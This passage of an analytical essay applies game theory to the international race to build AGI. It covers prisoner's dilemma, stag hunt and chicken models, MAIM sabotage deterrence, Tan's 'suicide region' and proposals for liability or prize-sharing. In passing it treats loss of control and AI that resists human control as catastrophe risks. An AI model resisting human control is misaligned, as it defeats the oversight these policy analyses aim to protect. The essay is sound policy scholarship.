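However large c is, restraint is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because the country loses c whatever it does. This assumes that both countries lose c if either accelerates, even if the careful one reaches AGI first. Suppose instead that they lose c only if an accelerated project wins. A country that stays at baseline against an accelerating rival then has a one-in-four chance of preventing the harm by reaching AGI first. If c is 10, staying at baseline yields −3.5, while accelerating yields −4. Restraint is dominant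 whenever c is above 8, so the third region reappears.

The model also assumes it is certain that exactly one country will develop AGI. This makes mutual restraint more attractive, because one of the two countries still gets AGI when both hold back. If mutual restraint had a one-in-four chance of leaving both with nothing, it would be worth 4.5 rather than 6. Accelerating alone would still be worth 5 when c is 3, so the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Because one country always develops AGI, "baseline" isn't a pause, and the model can't be used to predict whether countries would agree to stop.

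Assuming that only one country gets AGI has the opposite effect, because it makes second place look worse. If the runner-up could soon build its own AGI, B might be 7. The reward for accelerating would then fall to 0.75, too little to justify even a c of 1. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the fixed cost and the guaranteed arrival of AGI.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

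Racing is dominant if the players believe that the danger is low or the prize huge, even if they are wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since they have no experience of it. But a leader who dismisses superintelligence altogether has little reason to race for it. The prisoner's dilemma requires leaders who believe in the prize but not in the danger. Rendall and colleagues offer some evidence of this combination, quoting Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and observing that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the goals its makers intended.

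Some leaders might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about similar reasoning in the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red," which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war.

In the model, this attitude puts L below −D. It is a strong reason to race against a rival that is racing, but no reason to race against one that has stopped, because that rival won't win. Someone who holds it may still be in a stag hunt, but will need to be very confident that the rival will stop. In the earlier case, with L at −30 and D at 20, the player had to be 86% sure.

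Decision-makers may also stand to gain more than the people they represent. Grace points out that advanced AI might bring very long lives, so people alive today could miss out because of a delay that hardly matters to later generations. She wrote in Time in 2023 that most of us may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. If W is 50 for a company's leader and 10 for the public, and D is 20 for both, the leader's switch point is about 71% and the public's is about 33%. At a 40% chance of catastrophe, the public wants its side to pause if the other side does, but the leader wants to race whatever the other side does.

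A more public-spirited argument is that a country racing alone could take the time to be careful. This was part of Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead, and it contradicts the assumption that p is the same for one racer as for two. Suppose that two racers face a 40% chance of catastrophe but a lone racer faces only 20%. Racing alone is then worth 8 − 4 = 4, which is better than a joint pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma even though mutual racing is as dangerous as before. The argument fails if the lone racer hurries anyway or if its rival joins in.

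### The case for a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the premises behind the case for racing actually lead to a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. Those premises are that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect their own survival. The paper argues that if this is true, even the leading state faces three dangers.

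The first danger is war. A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear state would undermine that state's deterrent, so the state would have reason to attack the project before it was complete. The second is loss of control. The system would probably have to improve extremely fast to outmatch every other military and AI system, leaving little time to work out how to control it. The third is that whoever controlled the system could overpower the rest of their own country and end the democracy that advocates of racing want to defend.

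A state that raced alone would face all of these dangers, as the argument requires. A danger that arose only when both sides raced would lower P and leave T above R. The last danger supports the argument less than the other two because it lowers T for citizens but may raise it for their leaders, who would run the project and gain power from it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if verification was far from perfect, because a state can reasonably hold back without being certain that its rival will. They illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. (Their printed table lists the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, it would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11%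 chance that its rival will.

In another example from the same paper, holding back requires much more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as disastrous as losing control. Katzke and Futerman say that a state focused on survival would build. This can still be a stag hunt, because the United States would rather that neither side built. But if building carries a 10% risk whatever China does, the United States should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will too.

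The two examples differ because building alone is a terrible choice in the first and only a moderate gamble in the second. Katzke and Futerman say that the required confidence falls as the gap in value between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, but a wider gap doesn't always lower it. For it to fall, racing alone has to become worse. In the earlier model at p = 0.4, lowering L from −10 to −30 widens the gap by lowering the value of mutual racing from −8 to −14, yet the required confidence rises from 75% to 86%.

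In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in three steps.

| Claim | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing greatly increases the risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the boundary |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

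The change in the second row gives both players a stronger reason to want an agreement but no stronger reason to keep one, so it doesn't help either of them escape the dilemma. The next change makes racing alone no better than pausing together, though racing is still never the worse move. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that dominance may require a very large lead, and that a rival could prevent that lead by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. The last change reflects their view that cooperation would reduce the dangers and could include joint work on safety.

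They lower only the payoff for mutual racing, although several of the risks they describe, such as AI that resists human control, would also threaten a lone racer. If they had also lowered the payoff for racing alone (T) below 3, they would have had a stag hunt without needing the arguments about dominance and cooperation.

*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is that certain to race, and that a country which starts racing may convince its rival that it must race too. Convincing the rival would hardly matter in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival was going to race anyway, but in a stag hunt it could destroy an agreement that both sides would have kept.

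Evidence about China's intentions matters more in a stag hunt for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues say that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which is odd for a country in a race. Neither observation would change what a government did in a prisoner's dilemma.

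### What the disagreement is about

In these models, both sides can accept the same game theory and still disagree about which game is being played. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, distinguishes showing that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests from showing that the conditions for it hold now. In the W, L, D model, whether those conditions hold depends on p and on the size of D relative to W.

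| Size of D relative to W | Racing is dominant if p is below |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 67% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 33% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

Expert opinion about p doesn't settle which game the race is. Grace reported in Time that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad effects, such as human extinction, if AI became as capable as they were asked to imagine. At exactly 10%, the game is a stag hunt only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good.

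D could be more than nine times W, because W measures only what a player gains by winning now rather than pausing. If a pause just delays the benefits of AI until they are safer to collect, W may be small and D hundreds of times larger. If the pause would last forever, or the player expects to die before it ends, W could be enormous. Two people with the same estimate of p can therefore disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt if only one of them expects the pause to end.

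The two players can disagree in the same way. Suppose both accept the original values of W, L and D, but one puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% and the other at 10%. The worried player has the payoffs of a stag hunt, while the confident one has those of a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever the other does. As in the cap game, one tempted player is enough to prevent cooperation. If the worried player knows the other will race, it will race too, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

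Assurance alone won't solve this, because the confident player expects to gain 7 by racing alone. Either an agreement has to include a penalty of more than 7 for breaking it, or new evidence could raise that player's estimate of the danger above one third.

The more players there are, the more likely it is that at least one judges the danger to be low. When actors disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone, which Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse." If five developers judge the danger independently, and each has a 20% chance of putting it below the switch point, the chance that at least one does so is about 67%.

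Suspicion can have the same effect as real disagreement. Suppose that both players put the danger at 40%, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is confident and certain to race. Each can then be at most 70% sure that the other will hold back. Since they need to be 75% sure, both race, even though neither is confident. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries assess the risks in the same way and know it. On policy, they say that the United States and China would need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. In this example, that information would have to show each government both what the other is building and how dangerous the other thinks AI is.

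## When does the AI race become a game of chicken?

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the best reply to a rival that races is to race too. This is also true in the W, L, D model, because the chance of catastrophe there is the same whether one side races or both do. If a second racer makes catastrophe much more likely, joining the race can be worse than losing it, and the race becomes a game of chicken.

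### The danger that a second racer adds

W stays at 10, L at −10 and D at 20. Suppose a lone racer, who has time to be careful, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while two racers who hurry each other have a 60% chance.

| Outcome for a player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Races alone (T) | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 |
| Both pause (R) | 0 |
| Pauses alone (S) | 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × 20 = −11 |
| Both race (P) | 0.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 20 = −12 |

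A player should still race if its rival pauses, since racing yields 7 and pausing yields 0, but should now pause if its rival races, since −11 is slightly better than −12.

When both race, an even chance of winning 10 or losing 10 averages zero, so each player expects −20 times the chance of catastrophe. That is worse than −11 once the chance is above 11/20, or 55%. Below 55%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A modest increase in danger is therefore not enough to make the game chicken. In the earlier case of the careful lone racer, a second racer doubled the danger from 20% to 40%, but the game remained a prisoner's dilemma because the threshold there was 60%.

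Chicken also requires that racing alone be worth the risk, which gives four possible games.

| | A second racer adds little danger | A second racer adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing alone beats a joint pause** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **A joint pause beats racing alone** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

How much danger counts as "a lot" depends on how bad losing is compared with a catastrophe.

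| Values | Danger with one racer | Chicken if danger with two racers is above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 55% |
| Losing is no worse than a joint pause (L = 0) | 10% | 28% |
| Losing is as bad as a catastrophe (L = −20) | 10% | no level is high enough |
| A catastrophe is five times as bad (D = 100) | 5% | 14.5% |

Someone who would rather see humanity go extinct than lose to a rival is therefore never in a game of chicken, while someone who thinks extinction far worse than defeat could be in one after a fairly small rise in danger. *Against racing to AGI* comes close to the second view in a footnote, which suggests that human extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance, though the paper's payoff tables leave this out. This possibility is one reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain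 to race.

A second racer could add danger by leaving less time for safety work. If racing doubles the speed of development, as the same paper supposes for illustration, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Competition also draws labour away from safety, and a test that reveals a danger is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. A race between states could also raise the risk of war. AI that can locate missiles and submarines might make a first strike look feasible, and faster military decisions leave less time to correct a mistake. But in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating development could make relations between the powers more stable.

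Danger that a lone racer would create anyway doesn't make the race a game of chicken. If superintelligence is hard to control, catastrophe becomes more likely whether one side races or both do, which moves the game towards a stag hunt. Adding a second project doesn't by itself raise the risk much. Two projects that each carry an independent 10% risk have a 19% chance of at least one catastrophe, well short of 55%.

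Some models rule out chicken by assumption. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh make the danger depend only on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so a firm that is behind can race to catch up without adding to the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a player who waits has no effect on the chance of disaster, and finds that even a much larger disaster wouldn't change the decision to deploy AI. In its model of a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting keeps the peace. If a first strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy and requires no resources, it is worthwhile only when the prize outweighs the disaster.

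One side may also give way because it has a large lead, rather than because it fears a joint race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which a state that chooses safety over speed is slower but can still win. A country with a large lead may therefore choose safety, while the laggard, which has little chance otherwise, cuts corners to overtake it. The result looks like chicken, but the countries' positions determine who gives way, which the payoffs in the symmetric game do not.

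### Why the remedy changes

Good evidence that a rival is pausing helps in a stag hunt, but in chicken it gives a player a reason to race. Each player therefore wants the other to believe that it will race whatever happens. With the payoffs above, a player should pause only if it is more than 87.5% sure that its rival will race. If it is 90% sure, pausing is worth −9.9 and racing −10.1. If it thinks the chance is only 30%, pausing is worth −3.3 and racing 1.3, so a threat that the rival doesn't quite believe leads to the race it was meant to prevent.

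Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can make such a threat believable by giving up the freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy gains nothing by waiting for a retreat. A leader can get a similar effect from a public vow that would be humiliating to break. Bluffing also works, as long as the other side doesn't find out. Some threats are so destructive that nobody would believe a leader meant to carry them out. Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, which means deliberately creating a risk that neither side fully controls but that the other side can end by yielding.

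In 1971, the political scientist Glenn Snyder compared chicken with the prisoner's dilemma as models of international politics. He saw the prisoner's dilemma as two sides wanting to cooperate but failing to, and chicken as a contest in which each side tries to prevail over the other. A vow to race can win a game of chicken but changes nothing in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

In a stag hunt, the vow is harmful because even a modest suspicion can be enough to make both sides race. A government that talks tough because it thinks it is playing chicken may therefore start a race that neither side wanted. The opposite mistake is also harmful. A visible, binding promise to pause gives a rival the reassurance it needs in a stag hunt, but in chicken it lets the rival race alone, and the side that made the promise gets −11.

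### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known proposal for using threats in the AI race is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argued that any major power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate even after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM relies on pre-emption instead. A state disables a dangerous project before the project is complete, so the state doesn't need weapons that would survive an attack.

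In the game, the threat is an attempt to lower T. Suppose sabotage stops a lone racer's project with probability s, and a stopped project gives its owner a payoff of −3. Racing alone is then worth 7(1 − s) − 3s, which is below 0 only if sabotage works more than 70% of the time. If W were 50 instead of 10, sabotage would have to work more than 93% of the time. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, gives the winner a potentially infinite payoff, in which case no threat of sabotage would be enough if the sabotage could fail.

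How much a state loses from a failed attempt matters just as much. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who point out that a state loses its AI program whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack. In the example, that would reduce the loss from a stopped project from 3 to 0, and racing would be worth trying unless sabotage never failed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, and its rivals could respond in stages, starting with milder measures and making their growing alarm clear. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would make an all-out bid for dominance if it expected this response.

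Sabotage deters racing only if it is conditional, so that a state that holds back can expect its rivals to leave it alone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Neither country can respond to what the other does, so neither can use sabotage to punish racing or withhold it to reward restraint.

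Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play made cooperation possible in Skyrms's example, but the prospect of later rounds restrains a player only if it expects them to matter, and a decisive breakthrough could end the game. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

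War games have produced something like Root's first result. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but Abecassis had not seen sabotage stop development altogether. He calls this a limited sample, and players in an exercise don't face a real war. Still, the exercises suggest that sabotage may only delay a project. If so, a threat strong enough to deter would have to extend to other targets, which would bring a greater risk of escalation.

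### Seeing the line and being willing to act

MAIM can work only if states can see each other's progress, recognise when a rival has crossed a red line, and make credible threats to act. Critics have disputed all three assumptions.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm could matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. A state that misjudges its rival's progress may attack a harmless project or act too late. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side considers striking first because it fears that the other is about to. This spiral is more like a stag hunt than chicken, because neither side would strike if it were confident that the other wouldn't.

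Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would create this danger with or without MAIM. They propose inspections and other verification to reduce the danger. MIRI's analysis finds this circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also points out that security has to be strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere.

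The proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Abecassis objects that AI will take over this research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. He also thinks a recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would take months or years by most projections, and that a deterrent can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

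That precedent is only partly reassuring, because taking down a power grid is a sudden event that everyone would notice. According to Amodei, AI already helps with AI research, and there is no single day when it goes from helping with that research to running it.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, focus on whether a state would carry out its threat of sabotage. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In the example, a state that lets its rival race alone expects a payoff of −11. Sabotage that works 70% of the time raises this to −3.3, a gain of 7.7 before counting the risk of war. If war would lower the payoff by 100, sabotage is worthwhile only when the chance of starting one is below 7.7%.

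The racing state can try to raise that chance. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits itself in advance to massive retaliation, protects its AI projects and makes their progress hard to judge. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Each side would then be trying to convince the other that it won't back down, with war as the worst outcome for both, so deterrence would have replaced a race with a game of chicken over sabotage.

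Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to come to see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival, which would make sabotage look more like self-defence. They also argue that starting with small steps gives the other side a chance to back down. Small steps do give that chance, but they can also tempt a government to test how far its rival will go.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Assurance works only if both sides prefer a joint pause to racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that deterrence might buy time for safety work, but they expect it to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let dangerous AI projects do without the large data centres that make good targets. They could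 not determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race would carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

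## Does greater danger restrain a race?

A threat of sabotage is meant to deter racing by making it worse for the state that races. If AI could cause a global catastrophe, racing is already extremely dangerous, which might make states hold back without any threats. Two recent models give opposite results. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) concludes that even a far worse catastrophe wouldn't deter a state from deploying advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a bad enough one would make pausing the best choice for each state. The results differ because the models use different assumptions about what happens when a state holds back.

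### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan, a finance scholar, asks why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AGI while experts warn of disaster. According to investment theory, waiting to learn more is often better when an investment is uncertain and hard to reverse, sometimes even in a race for a single prize. Tan explains the two countries' behavior with a preemption game, in which each player can gain by moving before the other.

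The state that deploys AGI first, the leader, pays for the investment. If the AI is safe, the leader gets most or all of the prize and the follower gets the rest. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, the prize is worth 10, the investment costs 1 and the follower's share is zero.

| | Catastrophe costs 20 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
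| Leader | 9 − 2 − 1 = 6 | 9 − 100 − 1 = −92 |
| Follower | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 100 = −100 |
| Gain from leading | 8 | 8 |

The danger lowers both payoffs equally, so it doesn't change which one a state prefers. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In the second column, the leader expects a terrible result but still does better than the follower.

Tan then works out how large the prize must be before a state will deploy. A state prefers leading to following once the prize is worth more than about 1.1 (the investment cost divided by 0.9), however large the loss from a catastrophe. For deploying to be better than nothing, the prize must be worth 3.3 if that loss is 20, and 112 if it is 1,000. The "suicide region" lies between the lower and upper thresholds, where a state deploys AI even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper threshold, so the region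 grows. A prize of 10 is above the region when the loss is 20, but inside it when the loss is 1,000.

For a chance of catastrophe q, a catastrophe cost D, an investment cost I and a follower's share f below one half, the thresholds are:

- Leading beats following: I / [(1 − q)(1 − 2f)]
- Deploying beats nothing: (I + qD) / [(1 − q)(1 − f)]

Players in other models also race towards outcomes that are bad for them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once a market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

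The danger no longer cancels out if a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own AI a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's an 80% chance. Letting the rival go first then adds ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Avoiding this added risk is worth 2 if a catastrophe is a loss of 20, and 100 if it is a loss of 1,000, so the state has more reason to race as the danger grows. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in the way AI company leaders justify their work. A state that trusted its rival's AI more than its own would instead become more willing to wait as the danger grew.

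Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would lead governments to cooperate. It might convince both sides that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that harm cancels out, and with a saviour premium it would speed up the race. Tan thinks a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs. However, a disaster might also convince them that AI is less likely to be safe, which would make the prize less likely. If the chance of safe AI fell from 90% to 50%, the gain from leading would fall from 8 to 4. Governments would still have a reason to deploy, unless the prize were worth less than 2.

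### Changing the payoffs

One of Tan's remedies is a private liability that only the leader pays, so that it can't cancel out. A planner who cared about both states would count the catastrophe's harm to each. If that harm is 20 per state, the planner would deploy only once the prize was worth 5.6. Tan shows that the leader would wait for the same value if it faced a liability of 40, twice the harm to one state.

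Tan accepts that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, and that nobody might be left to collect the money. The leader would therefore have to post collateral in advance, and would lose it for deploying AI without a safety certificate, whether or not disaster followed. The collateral could be much smaller than the formula's penalty of 40. The leader would pay that penalty only in the one case in ten where the AI is unsafe, so a certain loss of 4 would have the same effect. A harder problem is finding someone who could make two sovereign states hand over the collateral.

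The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower gets 40%, the leader again waits until the prize is worth 5.6. As the catastrophe gets worse, the required share rises towards one half. Tan recommends both remedies, because a state that expects to lose its independence if it is defeated might willingly forfeit its collateral.

### When each state prefers to pause

Roussel and colleagues also model two states and a catastrophe that harms both equally. A state that races moves faster but, if it wins, has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing slows a state down but guarantees that its AI is safe. Four variables determine which choice is better.

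| Variable | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gap | How far the frontrunner is ahead, starting from 0 when the states are level |
| Winner's advantage | How much better a safe win is than a safe loss, from 0 (no better) to 1 (the loser gets nothing) |
| Cost of uncontrolled AI | How bad a catastrophe is, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 |
| Technological uncertainty | How weakly a lead or extra speed affects the chance of winning |

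Suppose that the states are level, the loser gets nothing and uncertainty is 0.1. A state that races against a paused rival then wins about 82% of the time. The paper's equations give these payoffs:

| | Catastrophe costs 1 | Catastrophe costs 5 | Catastrophe costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
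| Pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |

Roussel and colleagues call the situation Preemption when the cost is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is higher. In Safe Harmony, each state should pause even if it is certain that its rival will race.

The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Both race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

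More technological uncertainty makes pausing easier. When two states are level in the race, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two switch points from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the states always wins. Raising the variable instead makes the race less decisive, so a state gains less by hurrying.

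A more likely catastrophe affects the race differently from a worse one, because the model uses one number for both the risk a racing state takes and the speed it gains. If this number rises from 15% to 30%, a joint pause becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 0.6, down from 1.6. But a state that pauses alone then has only a 5% chance of winning, down from 18%, so it would pause against a racing rival only if the harm exceeded 21, up from 8.9.

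### What happens if a state waits

A simplified comparison, which appears in neither paper, shows why Tan's result differs. Let V be the leader's expected prize after costs, and let S here be the follower's expected prize. The leader's AI causes a catastrophe with probability q, and each state then loses D. If a state waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous AI with probability r. If neither deploys, the state gets 0.

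- Moving first is worth V − qD.
- Waiting is worth r(S − qD).
- Moving first is therefore better by V − rS − (1 − r)qD.

When r is 1, D disappears and leaves V − S, which is Tan's comparison between leading and following. When r is 0, the result is V − qD, which is Tan's test of whether deploying is better than nothing. Tan likewise writes that a state would return to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning if it could verify that its rival could not deploy for a long time.

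If V is 10, S is 0 and q is 0.1, the danger needed to deter a state depends heavily on r.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the state waits (r) | Waiting is better if D is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 |
| 1 | no level is high enough |

The rival faces the same choice, so r depends partly on what each state expects of the other. If D is 500, a state should wait if it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival will wait too. If D is 10,000, a 1% chance is enough. It can be an equilibrium for both states to wait or for both to deploy, as in a stag hunt. In this comparison, greater danger never removes the racing equilibrium, but it reduces the trust that states need to avoid it. Tan's result describes states without that trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also find that trust matters, because every equilibrium ends in disaster when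 trust is low.

Economists had found a similar pattern in ordinary investment. Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999), in *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, studied firms that know their own costs but not their rivals'. One of their examples is Wal-Mart's early expansion into towns too small for a second discount store. Suppose a firm with no rivals would wait until a project was worth twice its cost. If each 1% rise in the project's income brings a 2% chance that a rival will invest, then under their formula the firm should invest once the project is worth 1.33 times its cost. If the chance is 8%, the figure falls to 1.11. The benefit of waiting disappears completely when the firms know each other's costs and keep undercutting each other, or in the limit as the number of rivals grows indefinitely.

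Even then, a firm in their model doesn't invest at an expected loss, because a firm that loses the race gets zero. But in Tan's model, the follower can still suffer a catastrophe, so leading can be the better choice even when its expected payoff is negative.

### Making the danger smaller

In Safe Harmony, a state pauses even though it is certain that its rival will race. This happens because Roussel and colleagues give the paused state an 18% chance of winning with safe AI, so pausing can still make a catastrophe less likely. The value of r can't explain this result. If a paused state could never beat a racing one, racing against a racing rival would be better by 0.425, however harmful a catastrophe was. The cancellation effect would return and Safe Harmony would disappear, although a joint pause would still be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeded about 2.3.

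An 18% chance of winning against a racing state seems implausible for a state that has completely stopped developing AI. It is more plausible for one that keeps developing AI carefully, so the result supports pacing more strongly than a complete moratorium.

In these models, a catastrophe deters a state to the extent that the state can make it less likely by holding back. Delaying deployment could reduce the risk even if the rival is certain to deploy eventually. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but compares leading and following at the same moment and leaves the value of waiting for future work. Suppose that two years of research give AI a 90% chance of being safe. Under Tan's formula, a third year would raise that to about 97%. With V still at 10 and S at 0, if holding back delayed deployment by a year, it would be worthwhile for any D above about 146, even though the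 rival would certainly deploy at the end of that year.

Holding back can also help when each developer adds its own danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs that each contribute a third of the risk. A lab that slows down makes everyone safer whatever the others do, but it removes only a third of the danger that a joint slowdown would remove. It also gives up some of its chance of commercial leadership. The lab therefore takes the danger into account but gives it less than full weight.

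The labs in Gan's model also speed up when AI becomes safer. In one illustrative scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs didn't change their speed. But they raise the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%.

Gan uses the model to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. If every lab raised safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. If the labs also accepted a common limit on capability research, it would fall to 4%. These numbers depend on an assumed scenario, but the difference between them shows how much of the benefit of safety work a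 race can undo.

### Is the rival certain to deploy?

Tan responds to models that leave room for restraint, such as the one by Abraham and colleagues, by arguing that the race is already under way. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a policy version of Tan's argument, goes further and calls the alternative to racing "guaranteed defeat". That amounts to assuming that r is 1, which is the point in dispute.

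Tan's evidence includes huge data centre projects, export controls and OpenAI's decision to disband a safety team. This is good evidence that companies and governments are in a hurry to build AGI. It is weaker evidence that either government would knowingly risk its own destruction by deploying AGI, because a state can build it just to have the option of using it. The evidence also shows how each side behaves while the other is racing, whereas r is the chance that a rival would deploy if the first state held back. Two states that distrusted each other in a stag hunt would behave in much the same way.

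The history of public warnings doesn't settle the question either. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see a loss of control as increasingly harmful. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. Tan observes that the race accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of the danger, and takes this as support for the cancellation effect. But leaders who didn't believe the warnings would have sped up in either model.

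Tan's assumption becomes more plausible when there are many rivals. Suppose each rival has a 30% chance of deploying if a state waits. With one rival and the earlier values of V, S and q, a loss from catastrophe of more than about 143 would deter the state. With five rivals that decide independently, the chance that at least one deploys is about 83%, and the loss would have to be nearly 600 to deter the state.

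## What changes if the race has no finish line?

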